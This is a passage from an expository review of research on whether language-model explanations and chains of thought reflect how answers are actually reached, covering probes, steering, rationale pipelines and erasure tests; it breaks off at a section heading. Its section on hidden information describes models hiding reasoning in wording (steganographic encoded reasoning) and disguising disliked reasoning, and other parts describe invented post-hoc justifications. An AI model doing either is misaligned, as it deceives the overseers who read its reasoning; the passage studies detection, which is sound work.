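A language model computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token at each of its layers. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something from these activations, such as the model's eventual answer. If a probe can predict the answer before the model has written any reasoning, the activations already contain information about the answer at that point.

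Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked at the last possible moment before the reasoning, the colon in "Let's think step by step:". They used five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and four kinds of yes-or-no question. For each model and task, they averaged the activations at the colon over the training questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted one average from the other:

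w = μ(yes) − μ(no)

The resulting direction, w, separates the two answers. The more closely the activations for a new question align with w, the more strongly the probe predicts "yes". The researchers measured how often the probe ranked a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scores were at least 0.98 for spotting anachronisms and judging social behaviour, 0.81 to 0.96 for judging whether statements about sport were plausible, and only 0.69 to 0.88 for logical deduction. Reasoning also tended to help most on logical deduction, where it raised the largest model's accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6%. This suggests that more of the answer was formed during the reasoning on that task.

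A probe could pick up something that merely accompanies the answer, so Cox and colleagues also steered the model by adding multiples of w to its activations while it wrote. This changed answers more often than adding a random direction of the same size. In one case the model had correctly judged a sentence about Lionel Messi implausible. When steered towards "yes", it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and called the sentence plausible. In other cases the stated facts stayed true, but the conclusion no longer followed from them. Cox and colleagues acknowledge that they were still steering when the model wrote its final answer, so they may have pushed the answer directly instead of changing an earlier decision. On the one reasoning model they tried, they could sometimes predict the answer but seldom change it.

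*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studied how reasoning models decide whether to call an external tool. In some cases, the researchers could predict the decision before the first token of reasoning. Steering reversed the behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark, and the chain of thought often contained a justification for the new decision rather than objections to it.

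Decisions can also form during the reasoning. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) followed two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, through whole chains of thought on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions. At each point they tried to determine the model's final answer by using a probe to predict it from the activations so far, making the model answer immediately, and having another language model report whether the text so far indicated an answer. Probes that used a single token's activations did little better than guessing, so the researchers used one that learns how to weight the earlier tokens.

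On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, while the model reading the text took much longer to find an answer. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when a model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing without revealing it. They measured this by comparing how quickly the probe's accuracy and the reading model's accuracy rose. A score near zero means the two rose together. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, while GPT-OSS scored 0.435 and 0.227. In 215 of 522 MMLU chains from DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence started at 90% or higher and never fell below 90%.

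One of these chains answers a question about the term "New World Order". The probe was over 90% confident in option B from the beginning, yet the model wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times. On a question about Python, the probe first favoured an answer that is correct in Python 2, then switched when the model wrote that the question concerned Python 3. Such reconsiderations, realizations and reversals made up 2.0% of the steps in the consistently confident chains and 4.5% in the others, so they seem to reflect real uncertainty more than habit. But the researchers found no consistent pattern in whether the text or the probe changed first.

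The gap between probe and reader needs careful interpretation, because the researchers told the reader to report an answer only if the text supplied enough to identify one. A chain that fairly weighs four options without naming a favourite gives the reader nothing to report, but it doesn't say that the model has no favourite. The forced answers are stronger evidence, because they show that the model could already give its eventual answer without the rest of the text.

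Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tried to find the exact sentence at which a reasoning model settles on its answer. They cut each chain after every sentence, made the model answer, and recorded its confidence, pᵢ, after sentence i. The *commitment boundary* is the sentence that raises confidence most:

i* = the sentence with the largest pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

The change was usually sudden. In gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. On average, the boundary came 43–68% of the way through its chains, depending on the dataset, but only 13–23% of the way through a Gemma model's. Scalena and colleagues then trained probes to recognise from the activations whether the model had reached its final answer. On mathematics problems, the probes detected the boundary at the right sentence or up to two sentences later in 62% of chains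 for Gemma, 92% for gpt-oss and 98% for a Qwen model.

The researchers kept only chains in which reasoning had corrected a wrong answer and substantially raised the model's confidence. This excluded cases where the model had the right answer from the start, so these percentages don't measure how often models settle on an answer before reasoning. The results show that even when reasoning is needed, a large part of it can come after the answer has settled.

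Scalena and colleagues call this remaining text "epiphenomenal", meaning it has little or no effect on the answer. To test this, they altered numbers in the chains that gpt-oss wrote for competition mathematics. When they altered 20% of the numbers up to the boundary, the model kept its answer 61% of the time, compared with 95% when they altered the same share after the boundary. The comparison is somewhat uneven because they left the original working intact when altering the later text, but removed everything after the boundary when altering the earlier text. Even so, altering half of the later numbers changed 28% of the answers, so text that adds nothing when left alone can still influence the answer when it contains errors.

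The studies disagree about what determines when a model decides. Boppana and colleagues emphasize the question's difficulty, while Scalena and colleagues find that the choice of model matters more. In *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that choose actions and can abstain, the decision typically formed after the midpoint of the reasoning. The paper also warns that a probe applied at the end of a chain may just be detecting what the model has already written. Only a probe applied before the reasoning can show that the decision came before it.

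The results from models examined before they write any reasoning are close to what Kumar and Talukdar argued in 2020 from the design of a system, although Cox and colleagues, Boppana and colleagues, and Scalena and colleagues do not cite them. The results also narrow the objection, because early answers are common on some tasks and rare on others.

### Why an early answer does not make the text unfaithful

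If a model has already settled on an answer, the text it writes next did not cause that answer. Early commitment is therefore evidence of post-hoc reasoning, as Lanham and colleagues define it. The strength of this evidence depends on whether the model has really settled. A probe that predicts the answer might detect only a leaning, or a general concept such as "implausible" that usually leads to a particular answer, as Cox and colleagues suggest. On their anachronism questions, probes predicted the answer almost perfectly before the reasoning began. Yet every model changed more than half of its answers when the researchers replaced its reasoning with a misleading version, so the early answers were not final even though probes could predict them.

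Even when a model settles on an answer before writing its reasoning, the text may accurately describe how it reached that answer. Suppose a model recognises at once that free throws belong to basketball and that Messi plays football, concludes that "Messi shot a free throw" is implausible, and then writes exactly that. Its reasoning is both post-hoc and faithful. Lanham and colleagues accept this possibility, and note that reasoning which does shape the answer can still be unfaithful. They look for post-hoc reasoning because text that did not help produce the answer can misdescribe how the model reached it in more ways.

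A probe can't distinguish these cases, because it detects which answer the model favours but not why. For the question about "New World Order", the probe indicates that the model already favoured B, so the text makes the question seem more open than it was. It doesn't indicate whether the historical facts the model then cites led it to B.

Steering comes closer to testing the reasons themselves because the experimenter knows one cause of the answer, as in biased-context experiments. When a model calls Messi a basketball player after researchers have steered it towards "yes", its stated reason leaves out the steering that changed its answer. This shows that a model can invent a justification for an answer imposed on it, but not how often it does so without interference.

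## Are reasons faithful when the answer is computed from them alone?

When a model answers after writing a chain of thought, it still has access to the question, so it may ignore its own reasoning. Some pipelines prevent this by giving only the rationale to the model that predicts the answer. Researchers call such systems *faithful by construction* because their structure guarantees that the predictor's information about the case comes from the rationale. The e-SNLI pipeline has this design, with a label network that reads only the explanation, but most early examples used extractive rationales.

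### Hiding the rest of the text

In Lei and colleagues' beer-review system, the encoder predicts ratings from only the words that the generator keeps. The two parts are difficult to train together because neural networks normally learn through small adjustments that reduce error, but the generator can only keep a word or drop it. Lei and colleagues therefore had the generator give each word a probability of being kept, drew a few random selections using those probabilities, and adjusted the probabilities to favour selections with a low training loss.

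The random draws make the results unstable. In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) trained a version of this system from five random starting points to judge the sentiment of single sentences. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.49 to 0.83.

Their alternative, FRESH, has three parts that are never trained together. First, a model learns the task from the full text, but it is used only to score each word's importance, for example by attention weights. An extractor then keeps the highest-scoring words, up to a fixed share of the text. Finally, a separate classifier learns the task from the extracted words alone. The importance scores may misrepresent the first model, but this doesn't affect the guarantee, because the system discards that model's predictions. On full-length film reviews, the final classifier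 scored 0.94 while reading 30% of each review, compared with 0.95 for a model that read everything. The drop was larger on the single sentences, from 0.90 to 0.81.

The guarantee covers only which words the classifier could read. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say why the extractor chose those words or how the classifier used them. A passage also doesn't have to be carefully chosen to be enough for a prediction. People who read only FRESH's unbroken passages from film reviews judged the sentiment correctly 92% of the time, compared with 84% for randomly chosen passages of the same length.

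### A code between the two models

The words a generator keeps can also carry information that has nothing to do with their meaning. Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, describe a generator that keeps the first word of a text when the label is 0 and the last word when it is 1. Suppose it applies this rule to two invented beer reviews:

- negative: "Looks gross but smells of pine"
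- positive: "Looks bright and smells of pine"

An informative rationale would be "gross" for the first review and "bright" for the second. Under the rule, the predictor receives "Looks" for the first and "pine" for the second. Neither word indicates whether the beer is good, but the predictor can learn that a first word means negative and a last word means positive. It then gets every label right using only the rationale.

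The cost function that Lei and colleagues used would not prevent this. Both methods make no errors and keep one word per review. Keeping "gross", in the middle of the sentence, involves two switches between keeping and dropping, whereas keeping a word at either end involves only one:

cost of the informative rationale = 0 + λ₁ + 2λ₂

cost of the code = 0 + λ₁ + λ₂

In this example, training would slightly favour the code.

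A generator can use such a code only if it can already work out the label, which is the hidden first decision discussed in the previous section. Yu and colleagues found that making this decision explicit could worsen the problem. They gave the generator a label to justify, predicted from the full text, and it could pass that label on through its selection, for instance by keeping full stops for one class and commas for the other. The generator selected ". looks", "no" and "no" from a review that compared a beer to swamp water and called it "pretty gross".

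They added a third model, the *complement predictor*, which is trained to predict the label from the words left out. The generator learns to make the predictor succeed and the complement predictor fail. In the invented reviews, the code would leave out "gross" and "bright", the complement predictor would use them, and the generator would be penalized. With this addition, the rationale for the swamp-water beer included "cloudy", "pretty gross" and "no lacing".

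This forces the informative words into the rationale, but the predictor can still ignore them. A generator could keep "gross" and add a comma as a signal, and the predictor could rely on the comma.

Jacovi and Goldberg call rationales that carry information in such unexpected ways "Trojan explanations", and looked for signs of them in trained systems. They trained a new classifier to predict a system's decision from the positions of the words it had selected, without seeing the words themselves. For film reviews with two possible labels, the classifier was right 69% of the time for Lei and colleagues' system and 54% for FRESH. For news articles with four possible topics, it was right 41% and 35% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

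As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, this does not prove that the predictors used the pattern. It could also have an innocent cause, such as reviewers tending to put praise and complaints in different places. But the pattern revealed less about the answer with FRESH on four of the five datasets where they tested both systems. One would expect this if joint training encourages codes, because the FRESH extractor is not rewarded for helping the classifier.

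A selector can also determine the answer without an odd pattern. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a long review of a book holder that the customer finds sturdy but too expensive. If the selector passes on only the word "nice", the predictor can hardly answer anything but "positive". The rationale then fully explains the predictor's answer but omits how the selector weighed the good and bad points. The predictor still computes the answer from the rationale alone, but the selector has already largely determined that answer, and the guarantee doesn't cover the selector.

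### When the reasons are not enough

Extractive pipelines also rest on the assumption that the rationale contains enough information to make the prediction. This is reasonable for film reviews, but Wiegreffe and colleagues doubted that it holds for free-text rationales. For the hamburger question from CoS-E, the second model receives the three options and the sentence about a good time with friends, but not the question of what people are trying to do. The annotator wrote that sentence to accompany the question.

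To measure how much accuracy is lost when a model answers from rationales alone, the researchers trained one T5 model on human rationales and another on the same rationales together with the original input. Adding the input raised accuracy by 1.05 percentage points on e-SNLI, 5.58 on CoS-E v1.0 and 12.21 on CoS-E v1.11, a later version with five answer options. The gain on e-SNLI is probably small because its annotators were instructed to write explanations that made sense on their own.

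They then gave the rationale-only model rationales generated by two models. One was a self-rationalizing model. The other was the first half of a pipeline, a T5 model that had learned to explain without seeing labels.

| Dataset | Human rationale and input | Human rationale alone | Self-rationalizing model's rationale alone | Pipeline's rationale alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 98.72% | 97.67% | 90.52% | 89.11% |
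| CoS-E v1.0 | 90.42% | 84.84% | 62.00% | 53.47% |
| CoS-E v1.11 | 80.84% | 68.63% | 53.15% | 45.45% |

The pipeline's rationales were the least useful on every dataset. On CoS-E, an answering model that received the question and the pipeline's rationale was about 12 points less accurate than one that received only the question. Some of this loss may come from training, because the answering model had been trained on human rationales and not on bad ones.

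Wiegreffe and colleagues concluded that pipelines suit tasks where the evidence is in the text but are a poor choice for commonsense questions and inference. Their experiments support this as a claim about performance, but do not show that the self-rationalizing model is more faithful. The scores measure how clearly a rationale points to the correct answer, and a model that has learned to give answers has an advantage on that measure whether or not its rationale describes how it chose one. The researchers recognised this and separately tested whether the self-rationalizing model's answers and rationales were associated.

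Without the question, the second model may lack information it needs. But if it is given the question, as in the main CoS-E system and in chain-of-thought prompting, the answer is no longer guaranteed to come from the reasons alone.

### Separating the steps of a large language model

From 2022, several groups tried to restore the guarantee for larger models. *PINTO* (2022) is the closest to the old free-text pipelines. It prompts one language model to write rationales, so nobody has to collect human ones. A second model gets extra training that encourages it to follow the rationale when it answers, but does not guarantee that it will.

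Creswell and Shanahan (2022), in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, kept the guarantee that the answer is computed from the reasons alone and applied it to every step. Their system starts with a question and a list of statements. A selection model picks the statements to combine and refers to them by labels such as "sent 3", so that it can't invent facts. An inference model receives only those statements and writes what follows from them. The system adds this conclusion to the list and repeats the process.

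One question is how to reduce air traffic congestion at a busy airport. The system first combines the statements that a runway is a kind of pathway for airplanes and that airports have runways, and concludes that an airport runway is a kind of pathway for airplanes. It combines this with a statement that more pathways usually mean less congestion, and infers that more runways would reduce congestion. After each step, another model, the halter, determines whether there is enough information to answer. If so, the halter picks the option that best matches the last conclusion, without using the question again.

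To test whether the system depended on its reasoning, Creswell and Shanahan gave it random statements from other science problems. It then answered 9.4% of questions correctly, compared with 30.0% and 23.0% for two models that write a proof and an answer in one go. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because only the new system could reply "Unknown" instead of guessing, and guessing among four options, as in the airport question, would give 25%.

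A second test, on true-or-false logic problems, is more convincing. The researchers supplied the rules needed for each problem but left out the facts. Restoring the facts raised the new system's accuracy by 48.8 points, from 29.5%. It changed the other two models' accuracy by only 4.3 and 0.1 points, so their answers can hardly have depended on a valid proof.

The design ensures that each conclusion comes from the selected statements and that the answer comes from the last conclusion, but not that the conclusions are logically correct, as Creswell and Shanahan acknowledge. The selection model also sees the question, so it could choose statements that lead to an answer it already predicts. As in FRESH, the parts are trained separately and nothing rewards the whole system for correct answers, which removes the most obvious incentive to develop a code. The method also needs all the relevant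 facts in advance, which is rarely possible outside a benchmark.

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, used only prompts to separate the steps. When their model is asked whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore, it first breaks the question into two subquestions, when The Shins formed and when Paramore formed. It answers each subquestion in a fresh context that contains neither the original question nor the other subquestion. It then receives the original question with the answers, 1996 and 2004, and gives its final answer.

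The researchers also tested a version that wrote the same kind of subquestions and answers in a single context, which lets us distinguish the effect of the question-and-answer format from the effect of using separate contexts. In one experiment they put mistakes into the reasoning, and in another they had the user suggest a wrong answer.

| Method | Accuracy | Answers that changed after a mistake in the reasoning | Fall in accuracy after a wrong suggestion |
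|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 9.6% | 21.3 points |
| Subquestions in one context | 85.6% | 28.7% | 29.1 points |
| Subquestions in separate contexts | 81.8% | 33.6% | 9.2 points |

Most of the increased sensitivity to mistakes came from the format, since it appeared even when the model did everything in one context. The user's suggestion had less influence only when the method split the work across separate contexts. This makes sense, because the context in which the model works out when Paramore formed doesn't include the answer the user prefers.

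Some of the suggestion's effect remained because the final step still includes the original question. Radhakrishnan and colleagues note that the model can then disregard subanswers that don't fit its biases. The model also sees the question when it decides which subquestions to ask, so the method hides the question only while the model answers them. The method lowers accuracy by about four points, but it still does better than the 79.7% that the model achieved by answering directly after a few examples.

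### Letting a program compute the answer

Another solution is to have a conventional solver compute the answer instead of the language model. *Faithful and Useful Explanations by Large Language Models* (Lyu, 2024) presents Faithful CoT, a method Lyu first published with colleagues in 2023. A language model translates the question into a program, and a solver such as a Python interpreter runs the program to get the answer. The program can't be an explanation added afterwards, because the answer doesn't exist until the solver has run it. Early free-text pipelines usually lost accuracy, but Lyu reports that this method improved performance on maths word problems, planning, logical inference and questions that require several facts.

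*Logic-LM* (2023) divides the work in the same way for logic problems and describes the reasoning as guaranteed to be faithful as long as the translation is correct. That condition confuses whether the answer is reliable with whether the program is faithful to the calculation. Suppose someone buys 3 boxes of 4 pens and gives away 2, and the model writes 3 + 4 − 2 instead of 3 × 4 − 2. The solver returns 5, which is wrong, but the program still shows exactly how the system calculated it.

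The program doesn't show why the model wrote a plus sign, and even a correct translation doesn't show why the model chose its steps. A model might recognise at once that the answer is 10, then write a program that only prints 10 or one whose steps are chosen to produce 10. The solver would run either program. This is the dominant selector problem again, with a language model as the selector and a solver as the predictor that follows it. But a program has to state its steps in a form that anyone can check, so one that only prints 10 would be easy to spot.

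Translation is also a practical obstacle. *FLARE* (2024) points out that a solver needs code that runs, which leaves no room for looser reasoning. The hamburger question would be awkward to write as code, since friends usually eat together for enjoyment but not always. *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026) still treats translation errors as something to work around, and relaxes the strict logic when a problem doesn't fit it.

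In *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026) trained models with 2 to 4 billion parameters to write a graph in place of a chain of thought. Each node is either a number from the problem or an operation on earlier nodes, and a program computes the answer from the graph. Because a model could reach the right answer by a shortcut, their reinforcement learning also rewarded graphs whose intermediate values matched those of a reference solution. This removes the incentive to write an empty graph, but a model can still learn what a good solution looks like without using it to decide on an answer.

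Accuracy depended heavily on the task. On computer-generated arithmetic problems, the graph models averaged 59%, against 32% for models that had learned free-form reasoning by ordinary reinforcement learning. On MATH, which consists of competition problems, the graph models averaged 19% and the free-form models 61%. Senatorov and colleagues note that models can solve much of MATH from memory, which favours free-form answers, but 42 points is still a lot of accuracy to lose for a checkable solution.

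To test faithfulness, they had the models write their own answer after the graph, and they report that the models tended to derive it from the graph. This set-up no longer guarantees that the answer comes from the graph, because the model could ignore the graph. Training also rewarded the model whenever its written answer matched the graph's result, even if both were wrong. A model that settled on an answer first and built a graph to fit would earn the same reward, so agreement between the answer and the graph is weak evidence of faithfulness by itself.

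### Hidden information in the wording

Chains of thought could have a problem similar to the full stops and commas of 2019. Lanham and colleagues considered whether a model might store useful information in its punctuation or choice of words, where a human reader would miss it. They call this *encoded reasoning*, a form of steganography, which means hiding a message inside an ordinary-looking text. In the beer-review systems, two networks had to develop a shared code, but a language model reads its own chain of thought, so the same model would write and read the code.

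They suggest two ways in which training on human feedback could produce such a code. If people prefer short answers, training could reward a model for packing more information into fewer words. It could also reward the model for disguising reasoning that people dislike.

To test for encoded reasoning, the researchers had a language model reword the beginning of each chain. In one example, "Sound waves travel through matter" became "Sound waves require matter to travel". They did not give the rewording model the question, to avoid steering the text towards the right answer. The original model then continued from the reworded part and answered. The researchers did not reword the ending because a chain usually states its answer there, and a paraphrase would have repeated it. If the exact wording had carried information the model needed, accuracy should have fallen. It barely changed on almost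 all of the eight tasks, however much of the chain they reworded.

This is good evidence against one kind of code, in one 175-billion-parameter model from 2023. It is less informative about several of the tasks, because only AQuA had a large gain for paraphrasing to remove. Chains of thought raised accuracy by 15 points on AQuA's algebra problems and by less than five on six other tasks, and lowered it on the eighth. The model also wrote the rest of each chain itself, so it could have started encoding again.

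Paraphrasing also can't detect information conveyed by which facts a model mentions. If a selector bases its decision on "Iran" but passes on "disappointed" instead, replacing that word with "let down" leaves the answer unchanged. Similarly, a chain of thought that lists only the facts in favour of one option will still favour that option after any accurate rewording.

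## How did erasure tests check whether evidence was used?

An erasure test removes the facts in a rationale instead of rewording them. The experimenter deletes the words that an explanation marks as important and runs the model again. If the model relied on those words, its prediction should change more than it does when the experimenter deletes other words.

Researchers deleted highlighted text to teach classifiers to use human reasons before they used deletion to judge explanations. In *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (2007), Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko marked the phrases that justified the verdict in 1,800 film reviews. They made copies of each review, each with one marked phrase missing, and trained a classifier to be less confident about the copies than about the original. Accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. They also noticed that deletion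 leaves ungrammatical sentences, which might disrupt a more sophisticated system, and suggested replacing the words with a neutral placeholder.

The test came from image recognition. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) compared heat maps without asking people which looked best. They overwrote small squares of an image with random pixels, starting with the square that the heat map ranked highest, and recorded how fast the classifier's score fell. A good heat map should produce a steeper fall than overwriting squares in random order. On one dataset, a widely used kind of heat map did worse than random order.

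Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*, adapted this test to a network that sorted newsgroup posts into 20 topics. They deleted a word by setting the numbers that represent it to zero. They also ran the test in reverse on posts that the network had misclassified. Deleting the words that their preferred method scored as counting most heavily against the true topic raised accuracy, so the method could distinguish evidence for a topic from evidence against it.

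### The two ERASER scores

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) turned these experiments into a benchmark. It combines seven datasets, including e-SNLI, CoS-E, film reviews and clinical trial reports, in which people have highlighted the evidence for the right answer. It scores each explanation separately on plausibility, measured by agreement with the human highlights, and on faithfulness.

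There are two faithfulness scores. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class when it reads the whole input x, and let r be the rationale:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Both formulas use the class the model originally predicted, whether or not it was correct. This meets Jacovi and Goldberg's proposed rule against using gold labels, which Arras and colleagues had not followed.

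Suppose a model gives *contradiction* a probability of 0.90 for the e-SNLI pair about the adult who holds a stick and the adult who walks away empty-handed, and the rationale is the words "holds a stick" and "empty-handed". Without those words the probability falls to 0.35, so comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55. With only those words it is 0.80, so sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. A faithful rationale should have high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, *low* sufficiency. Either score can be negative if the model becomes more confident after losing part of the text.

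ERASER took these names from *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, which introduced the complement predictor, but changed their meaning. In the earlier paper, a rationale is comprehensive if the leftover words predict the label much less well than the rationale does, regardless of the model used. ERASER measures only how one trained model responds. The difference matters when that model never learned to use good evidence in the leftover words.

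An explanation could get a perfect sufficiency score, and usually a high comprehensiveness score, by selecting the entire text. The comparison therefore has to fix the length. For methods that give every word an importance score, DeYoung and colleagues removed the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and averaged the results, adapting a formula from Samek and colleagues:

average comprehensiveness = (d₀ + d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + d₄ + d₅) / 6

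Each d is the drop in probability at one stage, and d₀ is zero because no words have been removed yet. If the five later drops are 0.02, 0.08, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.50, the average is 1.20 / 6 = 0.20. Average sufficiency works the same way, except that the model receives only the top-ranked words. Since the size of the drops also depends on the model, DeYoung and colleagues reported the scores for randomly ranked words as a baseline.

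### LIME, gradients and attention

The erasure tests compared three ways of ranking words by importance. One used attention weights. Another used gradients, which measure how much the model's output would change if a word's numerical representation changed slightly. The third, LIME, makes many altered copies of a text, records the model's prediction for each, and fits a simple formula that estimates each word's contribution. All three explained the same model, so differences between their scores came from the explanations.

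| Ranking | Film reviews: agreement with people | Film reviews: comprehensiveness | Film reviews: sufficiency | e-SNLI: agreement with people | e-SNLI: comprehensiveness | e-SNLI: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.395 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.416 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.513 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
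| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.357 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

On film reviews, ranking the three methods by agreement with human highlights gave the opposite order from ranking them by comprehensiveness, which is how much the model's confidence fell when the words a method ranked highest were removed. Attention came first on agreement and last on comprehensiveness. It agreed best with people on five of the seven datasets, though not on e-SNLI, and had lower comprehensiveness than gradients on all seven. These results quantify the separation between plausibility and faithfulness that Jacovi and Goldberg described.

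On e-SNLI, attention barely beat random ranking on comprehensiveness and did worse than random on sufficiency. Every method scored poorly on sufficiency, perhaps partly because the average includes tests that keep only 1% or 5% of the words. An e-SNLI pair has about 16 words, so even 5% is less than one word, and a model can hardly compare two sentences when it receives almost nothing of either.

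LIME had the highest comprehensiveness on six of the seven datasets. However, it had an advantage because it chooses words by altering the text and measuring how the prediction changes, which is nearly what the test does. Its scores show that it predicts the effects of deletion well, but they are weaker evidence that it describes how the model handles the intact text.

The scores are also not very informative when the model performs poorly. On the clinical trial reports, attention agreed with human highlights far better than the other methods (0.506, against about 0.015), but deleting the words it weighted most heavily barely changed the model's confidence. The model scored only 0.429 on the task, and a model that has learned so little from the text may have no important words to find.

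DeYoung and colleagues did not run these tests on extractive pipelines because they regarded them as faithful by construction. They scored these systems only on how well they agreed with people. This left out the systems most prone to the hidden codes and dominant selectors described in the previous section. An erasure test on a pipeline's second model would not have revealed those problems anyway, since deleting a comma that carries a code would change the prediction just as deleting real evidence would.

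### Text unlike the training data

Deleting half a review removes evidence, but it also produces a text unlike the model's training data. The model's confidence might drop for either reason.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large the second effect can be. An image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant colour. New classifiers trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered images still contained most of the information needed for the task, but the original classifier could not use it.

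Their proposed test, *remove and retrain*, deletes the supposedly important parts from every training and test image, trains a new model, and measures its accuracy. They checked it on artificial data with 16 features, only 4 of them informative, and deliberately ranked the 12 useless features as most important. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as features were removed, which made this bad ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held until only informative features were left to remove.

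On real images, three popular methods, including gradients, appeared to work in tests on the original model. After retraining, they were no better than choosing pixels at random, and often worse.

But the retrained model is not the one that the explanation describes. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that if the new model's accuracy drops, the old model very probably used the missing inputs too. If accuracy doesn't drop, it is less certain that the old model ignored them. For example, an explanation of the program that told Christian documents from atheist ones by words in the message headers would be faithful if it named those words. But if an experimenter deleted them and retrained, the new model could learn to use words such as "scripture" instead and do nearly as well, and the correct explanation would score poorly on the test.

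Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) tried to fix this problem for text in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*. They masked a tenth of the words, retrained the model, and used the explanation method to rank the remaining words for the new model before masking more. If the new model relies on "liked" once "great" is masked, a faithful method should pick out "liked" next.

Their results gave less support to general verdicts about methods, because the ranking changed with the model and the task. They scored each method by how much further accuracy fell than under random masking, with 0% meaning no better than random. On SNLI, attention scored highest of four methods for an older type of network, at 36.5%, while integrated gradients, a gradient-based method that needs more computation than plain gradients, scored −13.9%. For RoBERTa, a larger pretrained model, integrated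 gradients came first with 56.7%.

Repeated retraining has its own flaw, which is that masking correctly identified evidence can raise accuracy. Suppose a method correctly identifies "bad" as evidence for a negative review, and the experimenter masks it in the negative reviews. Any "bad" that remains is now in a positive review, so the retrained model can learn that "bad" means *positive*. Madsen and colleagues point out that this can only make a method look less faithful than it is. They also accept that their test evaluates a type of model on a task rather than a particular trained model, and that the repeated retraining makes it hard to apply to large language models.

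### Training on the fragments from the start

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that Hooker and colleagues misdescribed the problem. They say that when replacing words changes a trained model's prediction, the replacement is clearly the cause, and that a model trained on such inputs would be a different model.

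One concern about erasure tests was what determines the model's response after a word is removed. For example, an experimenter might test an explanation of a model trained to judge the sentiment of single words by replacing the only word with a placeholder that never occurred in training. The model still returns a probability, but no data taught it what to return, so the number depends largely on its random starting weights and its designers' choices. People who read an importance score expect it to reflect what the model learned.

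This seems to me the better version of the objection.

The method of deletion also affects the result. Hase and colleagues removed the same random words from short film reviews in different ways, and accuracy fell by up to 10 points more when they set the numbers representing those words to zero than when they replaced the words with a placeholder.

Their remedy is to train the model, during its original training, on both each text and a copy that keeps only 5% to 50% of the words. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average across six datasets. Unlike remove and retrain, it lets an experimenter test the same model that makes the predictions, one explanation at a time. It does not help explain a model that already exists.

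Training models on fragments changed the scores substantially. Hase and colleagues tried many random selections of words for each text and kept the one that scored best. With ordinary models on SNLI, this gave an average sufficiency of −0.015, so the models were slightly more confident about a few chosen words than about the whole text. With models trained on fragments, the best selections scored 0.154, so the models were less confident about the chosen words than about the whole text. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, comprehensiveness fell from 0.558 with ordinary models to 0.316 with models trained on fragments. Some explanations of ordinary models had scored well because those models responded erratically to fragments.

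Random search also beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. Hase and colleagues recommended a more efficient search for the best-scoring words, provided that the model has been trained on fragments. But if an explanation is chosen for its score, that score can't independently confirm it. The explanation reliably shows what the model does with those words alone, but not how it combines them with the rest of the text.

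### Nothing to delete

None of these repairs made erasure suitable for free-text rationales, because an experimenter can't delete a step such as "implies using hands" from an input that never contained it. DeYoung and colleagues therefore used the highlights from e-SNLI and CoS-E but not the written explanations.

Deleting a free-text explanation can't show whether the model used it if the model wrote it after answering, because the answer is already fixed. In a pipeline whose second model reads only the rationale, deleting the rationale only confirms that the second model has no other input. Sufficiency tests, which keep the rationale and remove everything else, are also hard to apply because a free-text rationale may not make sense without the question.

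Experimenters could run erasure tests again with chains of thought, because the model's reasoning is part of its input when it answers, and they could cut that reasoning short.

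## What do truncated and corrupted chains of thought reveal?

If a model needs its reasoning to reach an answer, removing or corrupting part of that reasoning should change the answer. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues used this idea to build two tests for post-hoc reasoning. A *truncation test*, which they call early answering, cuts a chain of thought short and makes the model answer from what is left. A *corruption test* inserts a mistake into the chain.

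### Cutting the reasoning short

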